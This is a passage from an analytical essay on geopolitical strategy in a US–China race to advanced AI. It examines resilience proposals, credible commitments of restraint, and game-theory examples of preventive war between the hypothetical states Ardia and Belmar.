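Mazarr would rather make attacks pointless. In his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and Washington would use new capabilities with restraint. It would also watch Chinese progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr considers resilience most important, which includes hiding, dispersing and protecting AI sites and preparing society to cope with cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Each country would also keep enough ability to retaliate that nobody could expect to get away with a surprise attack.

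Resilience makes sabotage less likely to work, so a frightened government will accept less risk to attempt it. In the earlier calculation, leaders who saw a 30% chance of being dominated would accept up to an 18% risk of nuclear war for an attack with a 50% chance of working. If better protection cut that chance to 5%, they would accept a risk of only about 2%.

But protection takes time to build. Suppose Ardia starts moving its data centres underground, and Belmar expects its chance of stopping Ardia to fall from 50% today to 5% in three years. Belmar then has a deadline for acting, as Israel did before Iraq's reactor started running. Hendrycks and colleagues object to protected data centres for a similar reason, since a rival may see them as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan would be safest if both countries built their defences at the same pace, or before either felt threatened.

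*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar, also drawing on the Cold War. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it. In Powell's terms, a country that could counter whatever its rival built would face a smaller Δ. If both countries could do this, neither would have much to fear from coming second.

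RAND also argues that resilience could help countries recover from losing the race to advanced AI. In some plausible scenarios, a country that lost could pull ahead later because it managed the risks better. A government that believed this would be less desperate while it was behind.

These proposals depend on the shift being gradual. Mazarr thinks AI will improve faster in some fields than others, so neither side will get a sudden and complete advantage. He grants that governments might act rashly if they expected such an advantage, and that a single dramatic threshold could change everything. Even a gradual shift can lead to war if it lasts long enough, so his advice to stay roughly level matters more to the plan than his emphasis on resilience suggests. If one country falls behind, it also has more to gain by breaking the promise not to attack, which makes the promise harder to keep.

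Resilience reduces the harm from accidents, but it may make developers less careful. In the earlier game, a country gained 16 points by rushing alone, the shared harm was 30 points, and both countries tested as long as they trusted each other. If better defences cut the harm to 10, rushing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Two countries that had trusted each other would drop from 60 points each to 50. Two that were already rushing would rise from 30 to 50, so resilience is most valuable where countries are already rushing.

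### Making a promise believable

Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether the United States could earn Russia's trust. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made this easy. They call this restraint, and recommend it for the sake of America's own security.

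A simplified version of their model shows why this is hard. Suppose Ardia will soon be able to dominate Belmar. Ardia is either restrained, with nothing to gain from domination, or aggressive, with 50 points to gain, and Belmar can't tell which. Belmar would lose 40 points if dominated, and each country would lose 10 in a preventive war. Belmar therefore attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is more than 25%. Ardia can try to reassure Belmar by accepting one of four kinds of cost.

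| When Ardia pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive Ardia |
|---|---|---|
| **Only if it breaks its promise** | Loss of reputation | Holds it back if the loss is at least 50 |
| **Now, whatever it does later** | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | None |
| **Later, whatever it does** | Continued spending on the same work | None |
| **Now, with repayment if it keeps its promise** | Valuable assets held abroad | Holds it back if the assets are worth at least 50 |

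Belmar learns nothing if Ardia gives up points regardless of what it does later, because an aggressive Ardia has more reason to do this than a restrained one. A restrained Ardia would give up as many as 10 points to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would give up as many as 60, since it would avoid the war and then gain 50 by dominating Belmar.

Patell and Guest use the term "power shift problem" for the difficulty of making the penalty large enough. A state that dominates the world may not care much about its reputation, and a fine that looks enormous today might be small relative to an economy transformed by AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if breaking it benefited them.

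They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions can change. Suppose Belmar trusts Ardia's president completely, but every election has a 10% chance of replacing a restrained leader with one who would dominate Belmar. By the third election, the chance that such a leader has come to power exceeds 25%. The prospect of so much power might also change the president's own intentions.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The US government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over surprise attacks and covert action. It could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Regular diplomacy would let it find out whether rivals believed these assurances. Patell and Guest don't think any one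 measure would be enough, and some could backfire. New rules for AI weapons, for instance, might lead rivals to expect such weapons.

They also consider more ambitious mechanisms, which they regard as speculative and far from anything Washington would accept today.

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But they might be worth less than domination, or the United States might be strong enough to take them back.
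- **Active shields.** Some weapons might work only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could trick or alter them, and that the rest of the American arsenal wasn't enough for a first strike. A weapon that switches itself off outside certain borders would be easier to check than one that has to recognise aggression.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike could trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets. The United Nations used a milder version in 2015, when it arranged for sanctions on Iran to return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm could be disastrous, though, and the United States might build new systems without the trigger.

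The most complete reassurance would be to make domination impossible by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities or always refuses to help. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed. AI that only did ordinary research might still lead to inventions with military uses. An obedient system could also help to build a successor without the same limits.

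Reassuring a rival is easier when it doubts that the leader will be able to dominate it. In the example, Belmar was certain that Ardia would gain that ability, so Ardia had to persuade it that the chance of aggression was below 25%. If Belmar thinks there is only a 30% chance that Ardia will gain the ability, it stays at peace unless it thinks Ardia is more than 83% likely to use it. Modest evidence of good intentions might then be enough. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance might have to last only until rivals caught up. But as Ardia's system neared completion, Belmar would have fewer doubts about what the system could do, so a promise that kept the peace in the early years could fail at the end.

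Restraint can also conflict with the other remedies. Mazarr recommends hidden and dispersed data centres, but these would make it harder to prove that no secret system exists. Delaney notes that someone who wants America to race unopposed would also want credible commitments, because they would make China less likely to interfere. Ardia could therefore reassure Belmar in order to race more freely.

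Patell and Guest point out that better ways of making AI follow its specification, and of checking claims about it, would help with both restraint and safety. But a guarantee of restraint that lasted through every later generation of AI might have to prevent anyone from changing the AI's goals. Many researchers think people need to be able to change those goals to avoid accidents, so a guarantee meant to reassure rivals could make a mistake in them permanent.

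A believable promise could also remove one reason to skip tests. Ardia earlier skipped four months of testing because each month of waiting carried a 5% risk of attack, even though the tests would have made an accident 15 percentage points less likely. If a promise reduced that monthly risk to 1%, the four months would add only about 4 points of risk, so a government that had been skipping tests out of fear would now run them. Companies that skip tests to beat each other would still have the same reason to hurry, however much Belmar trusted their government.
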